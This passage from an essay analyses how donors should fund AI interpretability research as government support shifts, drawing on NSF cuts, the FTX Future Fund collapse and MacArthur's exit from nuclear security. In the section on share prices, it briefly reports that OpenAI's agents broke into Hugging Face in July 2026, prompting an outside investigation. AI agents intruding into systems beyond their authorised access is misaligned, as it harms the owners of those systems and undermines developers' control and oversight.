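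NSF ended grants on subjects such as diversity and misinformation but kept AI as a priority, so interpretability research was probably safer than most. However, NSF also suspended grants for reasons unrelated to the research. In July 2025 it suspended many grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, over allegations about antisemitism on campus and race-based admissions, as Higher Ed Dive reported. In August a court ordered the agency to restore them. A donor who shares the cost of a university project with NSF takes on this risk.

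### Proposed cuts and enacted budgets

The president proposes a budget each year, but Congress decides how much each agency gets. The table compares the proposed budgets for NSF with the amounts Congress approved, in billions of dollars. American fiscal years end in September.

| Stage | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget in the previous year | 9.06 | 8.75 |
| President's request | 3.90 | 3.96 |
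| House committee's bill | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Senate committee's bill | 9.00 | 8.83 |
| Enacted | 8.75 | Undecided in early December |

The early 2026 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), and the final 2026 figure comes from the American Institute of Physics. The 2027 figures come from the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026).

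The president requested a 57% cut for 2026, but Congress cut only 3.4%. A donor who planned around the request would have prepared for a loss more than 16 times the actual one. The House and Senate are still $1.8bn apart for 2027, and *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) gives 11 December as their deadline.

The president's 2026 budget request would have raised NSF's spending on AI by 3.1%, to $655m. It would also have cut the budget of NSF's computer science directorate, which usually funds AI research, by 65%, to $346m. At least $309m of the AI money would therefore have had to come from other parts of NSF. A donor who looked only at the AI total could have missed the threat to university computer scientists' funding.

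### Money that Congress provided and NSF held back

Congress also barred NSF from cutting any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level. NSF exceeded that limit for all six traditional research directorates, including computer science, according to Widder (2026) in *IMHO*, a column on science policy. Together, the six lost $860m, or 16%, although NSF's overall research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024.

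NSF also withheld $1.4bn that Congress had intended for research in fiscal 2026, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). This sum is separate from the $1.4bn in grants that NSF ended in 2025.

Quinn (2026) reports in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF had committed $6.3bn by mid-September, down from $8.1bn at the same point a year earlier. That is a 22% drop in a year when Congress cut NSF's budget by 3.4%. Agarwal (2026), in *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*, counts 474 grants from NSF's computer science directorate by early July, 43% below the average for the same period in 2021 to 2024.

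Part of this is delay, because Congress did not pass the budget until January. NSF does not have to return the unspent money, so some of it may still reach researchers, possibly including AI researchers. UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research* relays a report that the administration wants to spend the money on priorities including AI and quantum computing. An NSF spokesman said the agency had moved it to priorities of its own that fit the administration's plans.

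Some NSF staff suspected that cuts to their programmes were meant to pay for X-Labs, according to Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by up to 30%*. X-Labs contracts are worth $10m to $50m a year for each team. A professor who needs $300,000 a year to support a few students is unlikely to win one, so NSF could spend more on AI while many small interpretability groups lost funding.

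Delays also cause damage that budget totals do not show. One university told Agarwal that its researchers were waiting an average of 395 days for grants on proposals that NSF had selected. NSF told a researcher at another university that it would fund two proposals in spring 2025, but the money never came, and the researcher had to let a senior postdoctoral scientist go.

If a team costs $600,000 a year, a donor could cover a six-month gap for $300,000 and may save a much larger public grant from going to waste. But it is hard to know whether a gap will end. In *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang, 2026), the economist Joshua Rosenbloom says that people are less willing to spend their reserves when they can't tell a temporary shortfall from a permanent change. Some foundations rescued researchers in 2025 and 2026, but on a far smaller scale than federal funding.

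### Government AI institutes

The US AI Safety Institute survived the change of president but became CAISI in June 2025, with new priorities. The budget of its parent agency, NIST, rose 2.3% in fiscal 2026, according to AIP. A House panel's bill for 2027 would give NIST less than it has now (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding*). These NIST totals don't show how much the institute itself receives. The change in priorities may matter more to a donor than the budget, since a partner can keep all its staff and still stop doing the work that made it useful.

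In Britain, the Labour government that took office in July 2024 soon shelved £1.3bn of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, including an £800m supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers said the previous government had never set the money aside. In 2025 they revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750m. AISI survived the change of government and continued its work on advanced AI.

There is no sign so far that the change of government in 2026 has reduced AISI's budget. In October, the government promised the institute another £120m. But a growing public institute can drop a programme that researchers are waiting for, as AISI had already done with the second round of the Alignment Project.

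### The lead partnership after USAID

The clearest case of a public partner disappearing comes from outside AI. Lead in paint, spices and cookware damages children's brains, mostly in poor countries. In September 2024 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, launched the Partnership for a Lead-Free Future to reduce this harm. Open Philanthropy backed it through the Lead Exposure Action Fund, in which several donors pooled about $104m to spend by the end of 2027. The partners announced about $150m in total. If that includes the fund, the fund's donors supplied more than two thirds of it.

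Four months later the new Trump administration froze foreign aid. It then cancelled most of USAID's programmes and closed USAID as a separate agency in July 2025.

The donors' fund continued to pay for the work after the agency that had helped to launch it closed. Coefficient Giving kept the fund as one of its main programmes, and UNICEF remained as the partnership's coordinator.

USAID contributed more than money, however. It had offices in many of the affected countries, and its staff could raise the subject with ministers who decide whether to ban lead in paint. A foundation can pay for blood tests and technical advice, but it can't easily replace a large government's influence on other governments, so the campaign may have lost more than funding.

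The fund survived largely because its money was already committed and did not depend on USAID's. If the donors had agreed to pay only while USAID did, one government's decision would have ended both sources of funding. In AI safety, the equivalent of USAID's influence might be a public institute's access to unreleased models, which donors would also struggle to replace.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

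The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund financed by Sam Bankman-Fried and other leaders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It opened in February 2022, aimed to give at least $100m that year, and made AI safety one of its main causes. By September it had committed about $160m. In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, and it could not repay them. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

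Some grantees had hired people or signed leases expecting money that never came. Others had received their grants but could not safely spend them, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover gifts for its creditors. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose work includes mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, returned $1.25m because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, a group of charities with several FTX-supported projects, agreed in 2023 to repay about $27m.

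Even when NSF terminated grants, grantees generally did not risk having to repay money they had properly spent. A failed donor can therefore harm grantees more than a government that only stops paying.

The collapse also affected groups that had never taken money from FTX. Open Philanthropy invited the fund's grantees to apply for support. With many more applicants and less money in the field, it paused most new commitments in this area and then became more selective. A team with a grant from each donor would have lost its FTX money just as its Open Philanthropy grant became harder to renew.

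Open Philanthropy had already been through a milder shock in 2022. It had tentatively planned to give $500m to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help poor people, but cut this to $350m, mainly because falling share prices had shrunk its main donors' wealth. According to Smith, those donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided most of the $7bn that Coefficient Giving has given away since it began. Grantees can therefore be exposed to changes in one couple's wealth even when the funder is careful and solvent.

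Donors also stop funding causes they can still afford to support. Open Philanthropy ended its criminal justice programme in 2021, though it paid for a transition by giving $50m to a new organisation that continued the work. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several smaller causes, including research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Researchers have no more right to appeal when a donor loses interest than when an NSF grant no longer fits the agency's priorities.

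### Donations that depend on AI shares

The next large donors to AI safety are likely to have made their money from AI. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees held about $370bn for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% of it each year, they would give about $37bn annually.

That is a projection, and nobody has promised the money. It depends on the value of the shares and how quickly their owners give. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich points out that wealthy people have usually given only 1% to 1.5% a year. American private foundations generally have to pay out 5%. The table shows the yearly total, in billions of dollars, under different assumptions.

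| Value of the assets | 1.5% given each year | 5% given each year | 10% given each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 (shares halve) | 2.8 | 9.3 | 18.5 |
| 370 (Ransohoff's estimate) | 5.6 | 18.5 | 37.0 |
| 740 (shares double) | 11.1 | 37.0 | 74.0 |

The highest figure is more than 26 times the lowest. Reich worries that new donors will leave their money in donor-advised funds, accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but have no minimum payout. Berger is less concerned, because these accounts pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich also thinks the $40bn could be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years may want to give before it does.

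Most of this money will go to other causes. But if donors gave interpretability 1% of even the smallest total in the table, the field would receive $28m a year, compared with the roughly $3m a year that AI Forge might provide. Private money could therefore be worth more to the field than a small, dependable public programme, even if some of it never arrives.

Anthropic's share price has changed quickly since the company went public. The company sold shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026, and they closed 17% higher that day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. According to Fortune, they fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December.

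Suppose an early employee had promised 100,000 shares to an interpretability laboratory. The shares would have been worth $8.3m at the offer price, $9.7m at the end of the first day of trading and about $12m on 4 December. The laboratory could not safely hire staff on the assumption that it would receive $12m. If the employee had promised $10m in cash instead, the employee would have borne the risk of changes in the share price. Raising that sum would have meant selling about 120,000 shares at the offer price but only 83,000 on 4 December. Early shareholders in a newly listed company also usually have to wait some months before they can sell.

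Share prices also matter to independent verification. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which is funded largely by grants from Coefficient Giving. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if new donors' AI shares lose value, the budget for such checks will shrink when they are most needed.

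The first half of that argument is sound, but it is less clear that the need would grow. A crash could make AI safer for a while if companies could no longer afford to train larger models, but it could also lead them to cut their own interpretability teams. In that case, outside researchers would lose donations while companies were doing less of the work. Donors can reduce this risk by selling shares while prices are high and setting the money aside for several years of grants.

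### The chance of losing both funders

A team with both a public and a private funder is less likely to lose all its funding than a team with only one, but how much less likely depends on the terms of the grants. Suppose the public funder renews with probability 0.7 and the private funder independently renews with probability 0.85. Both withdraw with probability 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, so the team keeps at least one funder 95.5% of the time.

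If each funder's grant is conditional on a match from the other, the project survives only if both renew. The probability of that is 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, or 59.5%, which is lower than the project's chance of surviving with the public funder alone.

Both probabilities are assumptions, and the one for private funding may be too high. Shekhtman and colleagues found that only 69% of donors' funding relationships in American science continued from one year to the next, although long-standing ones were much more likely to continue.

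The decisions may also be linked. A crash in AI shares could shrink donors' wealth and make AI a less popular cause in Congress. Suppose such a shock happens 10% of the time and makes both funders withdraw. For the overall renewal rates to stay at 70% and 85%, the funders must renew with probabilities of about 0.778 and 0.944 when there is no shock. The table compares the results.

| Outcome | Independent decisions | With a shared shock |
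|---|---|---|
| Both renew | 59.5% | 66.1% |
| Only one renews | 36.0% | 22.8% |
| Neither renews | 4.5% | 11.1% |
| At least one renews | 95.5% | 88.9% |

The shock more than doubles the chance of losing both funders, even though each funder is as reliable as before. If their withdrawals were linked as closely as possible, the private funder would withdraw only when the public one did too. The team would then keep at least one funder 85% of the time, the same as with the private funder alone.

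A shared shock raises the chance that a project with a two-way matching condition survives from 59.5% to 66.1%, because funders who tend to leave together also tend to stay together.

A matching condition lowers the team's expected budget unless it makes the public funder much more likely to renew. If each funder gives $1m a year and decides independently, the team can expect an average of $1.55m without matching. With matching, the average falls to $1.19m, because the team receives either $2m or nothing. To make up the difference, the condition would have to raise the public funder's chance of renewal from 70% to about 91%. It could do so if officials fear losing the donor's money, but a public funder facing a general budget freeze may be unable to renew.

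The risk also grows with each renewal. A four-year project funded by yearly grants must be renewed three times. If the chances stay the same each year, the public funder stays to the end 34% of the time and the private one 61%. At least one of them stays 75% of the time, but a project with two-way matching, which needs both, survives 21% of the time. For a doctoral student, one four-year grant from a fairly reliable funder is much safer than yearly grants from two funders who have each promised to withdraw if the other does.

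### Which commitments have held

In these cases, the form of a commitment was a better guide to whether it held than the kind of funder. Funders that had already set money aside kept giving. The lead fund continued to make grants after losing its government partner, and the Moore Foundation, which has an endowment, added support for researchers while federal agencies were cutting theirs. The FTX Future Fund had nothing comparable to an endowment, and its grants depended on a few people at one company staying wealthy.

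Multi-year grants had a mixed record. By the rough estimate above, NSF honoured more than nine in ten of its existing grants, better than the 70% in the renewal example, but many of the FTX fund's grantees lost money they had been promised. The bigger problem at NSF was the fall in new grants, so researchers near the end of a public grant were at greater risk of losing funding than those who had just won one.

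With annual budgets, it matters which branch of government decides. Congress has twice refused to halve NSF's budget, or looks likely to, but a donor who relied on the enacted total would have overestimated what reached researchers in 2026. Riddle (2026), in *President Trump aimed to cut science funding*, adds that restoring budgets does not necessarily bring back the programmes that agencies had cut. Records of signed grants and payments are a safer guide than the president's request or the enacted budget.

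Plans without committed funding were the least reliable in both sectors. Examples include Britain's first plan for the Edinburgh supercomputer and the $150m that GiveWell's charities hoped for but did not get.

A few well-known failures cannot show whether governments or donors are more dependable in general, because the press rarely reports on grants that arrive on time. A donor planning to share the cost of an interpretability project can still check whether the other funder has set the money aside, who could cancel the funding, and how much notice the researchers would get.

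## Comparing a donor's options of leaving, co-funding and moving

When a new public programme starts, a donor that already funds interpretability research can spend the money on other causes, pay into the programme, move to interpretability work that government neglects, or keep funding the same work on its own. The best choice depends mainly on how good the neglected work is and how likely the government is to withdraw.

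### The case for each response

Leaving makes most sense for a donor that supports many causes. If a university laboratory would get its money from DARPA anyway, another $1m from a foundation buys little extra research there, while the same $1m might pay for pandemic preparedness that nobody else would fund. But AI Forge may provide only about $3m a year for interpretability, so a donor that withdrew more than that would shrink the field. Leaving is also hard to undo, because a donor that comes back three years later can restore a team's budget, but the researchers may have taken other jobs.

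Co-funding suits a donor with few staff, because the agency finds the applicants, organises the expert review and supervises the grants. If the donor's offer persuades the agency to spend more than it had planned, the gift also brings in extra public money. But the donor usually gives up control over which projects win. In the two pooled AI safety programmes, little of the money clearly went to interpretability. The agency may also use the gift to replace its own money.

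A donor who moves avoids paying for what government already covers. AI Forge's rules leave obvious gaps, such as research that takes several years, small foreign groups and independent verification, and grants there keep most of their value whether or not the programme survives. However, other funders may have neglected a subject because it is unpromising. The donor's staff also have to learn the new subject, and the donor's old grantees lose a funder.

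A donor that stays and funds the same work independently can keep its teams going if Congress cuts the public programme. Its grants would then be more valuable because few others would be paying for the work. The donor can also back good ideas that an agency's reviewers have rejected. While the government keeps paying, though, the donor may duplicate public grants or bid up the salaries of the same few researchers.

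### An example with a $10m budget

Suppose a donor has $10m to spend, and let q be the chance that the government withdraws before the work is finished. The table compares three of the responses, using invented scores for how much useful research each produces.

| Response | Government stays | Government withdraws | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-fund | 10 | 4 | 10 − 6q |
| Move | 9 | 9 | 9 |
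| Stay independently | 6 | 14 | 6 + 8q |

Co-funding is worth 4 if the government withdraws, because the shared projects lose their public money halfway through. Staying is worth 14 in that case, because the donor's money keeps together teams that would otherwise break up. The expected value is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For co-funding it is 10(1 − q) + 4q, or 10 − 6q.

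Co-funding beats moving when 10 − 6q is more than 9, which means q is below 1/6, or about 17%. Staying beats moving when 6 + 8q is more than 9, which means q is above 3/8, or 37.5%. Between those two values, moving is the best option. At a q of 30%, for example, moving is worth 9, staying 8.4 and co-funding 8.2.

Leaving is the best option only if the donor's best other use of the $10m beats all three. That use must be worth more than 9 whatever the government does, more than 9.4 if q is 10%, and more than 10 if q is 50%. This is the hardest comparison, because the donor has to measure interpretability research and, say, malaria prevention on the same scale.

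The next table changes one score at a time by a single point.

| Change | Co-funding wins if q is | Moving wins if q is | Staying wins if q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 17% | 17% to 38% | Above 38% |
| Moving is worth 8 | Below 29% | Never | Above 29% |
| Moving is worth 10 | Never | Below 50% | Above 50% |
| Co-funding is worth 9 if government stays | Never | Below 38% | Above 38% |
| Co-funding is worth 11 if government stays | Below 29% | 29% to 38% | Above 38% |
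| Co-funding is worth 3 if government withdraws | Below 14% | 14% to 38% | Above 38% |
| Staying is worth 5 if government stays | Below 17% | 17% to 44% | Above 44% |
| Staying is worth 13 if government withdraws | Below 17% | 17% to 43% | Above 43% |

The value of moving matters most, because it affects both cut-offs. If it falls by one point, moving is never the best option. If it rises by one point, moving is best whenever the government is more likely to stay than to withdraw. A donor may therefore learn more from a small call for proposals in neglected areas than from trying to predict the next federal budget.

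The example assumes that q is the same whatever the donor does, but an agency may be more likely to continue a programme if stopping would let down a co-funder. If co-funding reduced q from 30% to 15%, it would be worth 9.1, slightly more than moving. The example also treats the $10m as indivisible. In practice, returns usually fall after the best few grants in each category, which is a reason to divide the money.

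A donor with perfect foresight would co-fund if the government was going to stay and fund independently if it was not, for an expected value of 10 + 4q. If q is 30%, that is 11.2, or 2.2 more than moving. No donor has perfect foresight, but the gap shows why it can be worth keeping some money uncommitted.

### How the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American grantmaker, stopped funding nuclear security in 2023. It did not leave because of a new public programme, so its departure shows how a donor's exit can harm a small field, but not whether government money displaces donors.

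The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts the foundation's earlier spending on nuclear security at $460m over three decades. In 2015 the foundation adopted a more specific goal, an international agreement by 2030 to stop producing the uranium and plutonium used in weapons and eliminate existing stockpiles. It hired the consultancy ORS Impact to evaluate this strategy. In *Nuclear Challenges*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) counted 228 grants to 88 organisations, worth $100.8m. They found that grantees had contributed to some practical decisions, such as closing a plutonium plant in South Carolina, but saw no evidence that relations between countries were becoming stable enough for a global agreement.

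The MacArthur Foundation reported in its published summary that there was no "clear line of sight" to the strategy's later goals. It also cautioned that the evaluators had not assessed the wider nuclear field or the grantees' work in general. The findings were therefore a good reason to drop the 2030 goal, but a much weaker reason to leave nuclear security altogether. A donor could make the same mistake by leaving interpretability because no one had fully explained a large model.

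The MacArthur Foundation told its grantees in February 2021 that it was leaving, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. It gave them three years' notice and about $30m in final grants. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, argued that five to ten years was too short to expect a transformation in this field.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that ten core organisations shared $12.8m in flexible support from the final grants, and that nearly half of them found some replacement money. Most of the ten still worried about keeping up their work. A few grantees in another part of the programme reported that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly because funding was short. Recent arrivals to interpretability would probably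 also be the most exposed if a large donor left, since they have had the least time to find other funders.

One grantee, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, lost a grant of $335,000 a year. Tierney, its executive director, said its yearly budget was around $1.2m, so the grant had supplied about 28% of its income. Three years later he told Inside Philanthropy that the organisation was stable and would adjust. The head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called the foundation's withdrawal disruptive.

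The field's total funding fell from $83.7m in 2018 to $33.5m in 2020 and $27.2m in 2021, according to the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. The 60% drop between 2018 and 2020 came before the foundation announced its decision to grantees, so the announcement cannot have caused it.

In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47m a year, roughly $15m of it from MacArthur. She forecast a gap of only about $5m a year after 2023, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10m. It is unclear whether she was right. Carnegie Corporation of New York reported in *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) that support for research and new experts had "dwindled", but gave no total.

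Carnegie and several other donors responded by promising up to $10.2m for a joint fund, initially planned to last two years. That is about $5m a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give, and some of it may be money that these donors would have spent on nuclear security anyway. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the first call drew nearly 500 applications. The donors found more than $68m of promising proposals and awarded $5.4m, about 8% of that. The gap suggests that the remaining donors could have used MacArthur's help, but it doesn't measure the damage MacArthur did by leaving, because applicants for research money nearly always ask for more than funders have.

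Persbo and Seyle (2025) write in *Reclaiming Relevance* that 75 foundations made grants in international security in 1984, but only 25 did in 1994. More large foundations left in the following decade. Many organisations turned to governments for money, but that funding also shrank over time. A donor that leaves interpretability because government now funds it risks leaving the field short of money if government funding later shrinks too.

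AI safety is currently gaining donors, whereas nuclear security was losing them, so a donor that left interpretability would be easier to replace, unless it were as large as Coefficient Giving. A donor that does leave could follow the advice of MacArthur's staff to plan the end of a programme from the start and keep coordinating with the foundations that remain.

### Contract terms that change the answer

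Co-funding is safer when the government commits its money for several years. If the government has a 10% chance of withdrawing at each of a four-year project's three renewals, it has a 27% chance of withdrawing at some point. In the example, co-funding is better than moving at 10% but worse at 27%. A donor might therefore refuse to join a programme with yearly renewals but accept if the agency sets aside all four years' money at the start. The agency could still cancel, as NSF has done with some existing grants, so a long contract reduces q but not to zero.

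The donor's own commitment should also be long. Toma argues that organisations find it hard to take risks or attract talented people without large, flexible grants that last several years. The Associated Press article *Marguerite Casey Foundation plans to give at least $50M annually* describes a foundation that covers a quarter of its grantees' budgets for five years. Grants like these let researchers plan ahead, and a team would still have three quarters of its income if the foundation left.

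A bridge grant pays researchers for a limited time if public funding lapses. Suppose the donor puts $8m into the public programme and holds $2m in reserve for a bridge grant. If the government stays, the reserve reaches researchers later, so co-funding is worth 9.5 instead of 10. If the government withdraws, teams can finish their experiments and look for other support, so co-funding is worth 8 instead of 4. The expected value of co-funding is then 9.5 − 1.5q, which is higher than the value of moving whenever q is below 1/3, twice the original limit.

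The contract needs to define a lapse, because agencies often delay payments without formally cancelling anything. The definition could be 90 days without an expected payment. The reserve should also be small, because officials who know that a foundation will take over the whole project can cut the public grant without facing much complaint. A reserve of six months' salaries would protect the researchers without relieving the government of its responsibility.

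A donor with a say in choosing grants could direct more of the shared money to interpretability, which would make co-funding more valuable. If this raised the value of co-funding from 10 to 11 while the government stays, co-funding would be better than moving for any q up to 29%, instead of 17%. But an agency may be unwilling to share decisions about public money, and NSF gave the donors in its joint programme no vote.

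Persbo and Seyle describe a compromise among nuclear donors, in which applicants send one proposal to the whole group and each donor chooses which projects to fund, possibly with matching money for those projects. A donor and a government agency could share applications in the same way and keep separate budgets. However, the nuclear fund's founding members are all private, so it is not evidence that an agency would agree. Seyle also works for one of those members, PAX sapiens, and has an interest in presenting the arrangement favourably.

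Freedom to publish matters most when researchers may find something a funder would rather not hear. Suppose a team tests ten interpretability tools, and six work and four fail. If the funder blocks publication of two of the failures, readers see six successes out of eight, a success rate of 75% instead of 60%. Readers who know the funder can do this will also have less reason to trust the favourable results.

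The magazine Asterisk says that it receives money from Coefficient Giving but keeps full editorial control. A research contract can contain a similar promise. It might give the funder 30 days to identify security secrets or personal data, but no right to change the conclusions or to withhold the final payment because of them. If a government partner insists on a veto, the donor should pay for that part of the work separately.

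### Who should set the research agenda

Some people object that donors should not steer public research at all. In a debate with Alexander Berger, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich described big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". He considers this an exercise of power that citizens should scrutinise even when the donor means well. Citizens also pay for part of it, because donors receive tax deductions.

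This objection applies most strongly to co-funding that gives the donor a role in selecting grants. A foundation that contributes $5m alongside $15m of public money and helps choose the recipients influences how an agency spends other people's taxes, which it would not do by paying for its own projects.

Reich would keep foundations for two reasons, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013). Foundations can support public goods that differ from the official choice, which he calls pluralism. They can also take risks over longer periods than companies or elected politicians will accept, which he calls discovery. In the debate he added that a successful experiment should then "audition" for public support, usually before a legislature that could adopt it. On this view, a donor may spend ten years on an unproven interpretability method,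 but voters' representatives should decide whether it becomes a national programme.

Defenders of philanthropy reply that majorities neglect some people and some opinions. Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors* credits Reich with arguing that foundations can give minority views a protected outlet. Berger gives the example of a malaria vaccine, whose beneficiaries cannot vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies. He told Smith that philanthropy is well suited to causes with a strong ethical case but no prospect of majority support. People outside the United States and Britain also have no vote on AI Forge or the Alignment Project, although a failure in an American AI system could harm them.

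Donors can also pay for criticism of government. Boston Review's *Policy Advocates* counts campaigning for policy changes as a form of pluralism. Toma argues that private donors are needed to check governments that see nuclear weapons mainly in terms of national security. Similarly, a foundation could pay researchers to look for hidden faults in AI systems that the armed forces use, if the researchers could get access.

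This reply does not show that the money has to come from rich people. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* suggests reducing the tax advantages of foundations and spending the proceeds on a public contest. Anyone could propose a project, and a jury or lottery would choose the winners. The essay also questions whether official policy really neglects the opinions of the rich. That is a fair question about AI, because AI companies helped choose AI Forge's research problems and some AI safety donors own shares in such companies. Giving one of these donors a seat on a selection panel could strengthen an interest that already influences government. But no government is running such a contest for AI research, so for now a critic of official policy will usually need a private donor.

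Berger thinks Reich demands too much justification. Berger regards a large gift as an extension of the small gifts that ordinary people make according to their own values. Reich answers that this does not explain why the public should subsidise large gifts. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich proposes judging foundations by whether they contribute something distinctive to pluralism and discovery. A donor that moves to neglected work or pays for independent criticism can pass that test fairly easily, but one that mainly adds money to an agency's existing plans will find it harder.

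A donor that still wants to co-fund can partly answer the objection by publishing its agreement with the agency and letting independent reviewers choose the grants. But in the example, giving up the seat reduces the value of co-funding from 11 to 10, so the donor should join only if the chance of the government withdrawing is below 17%, rather than below 29%.
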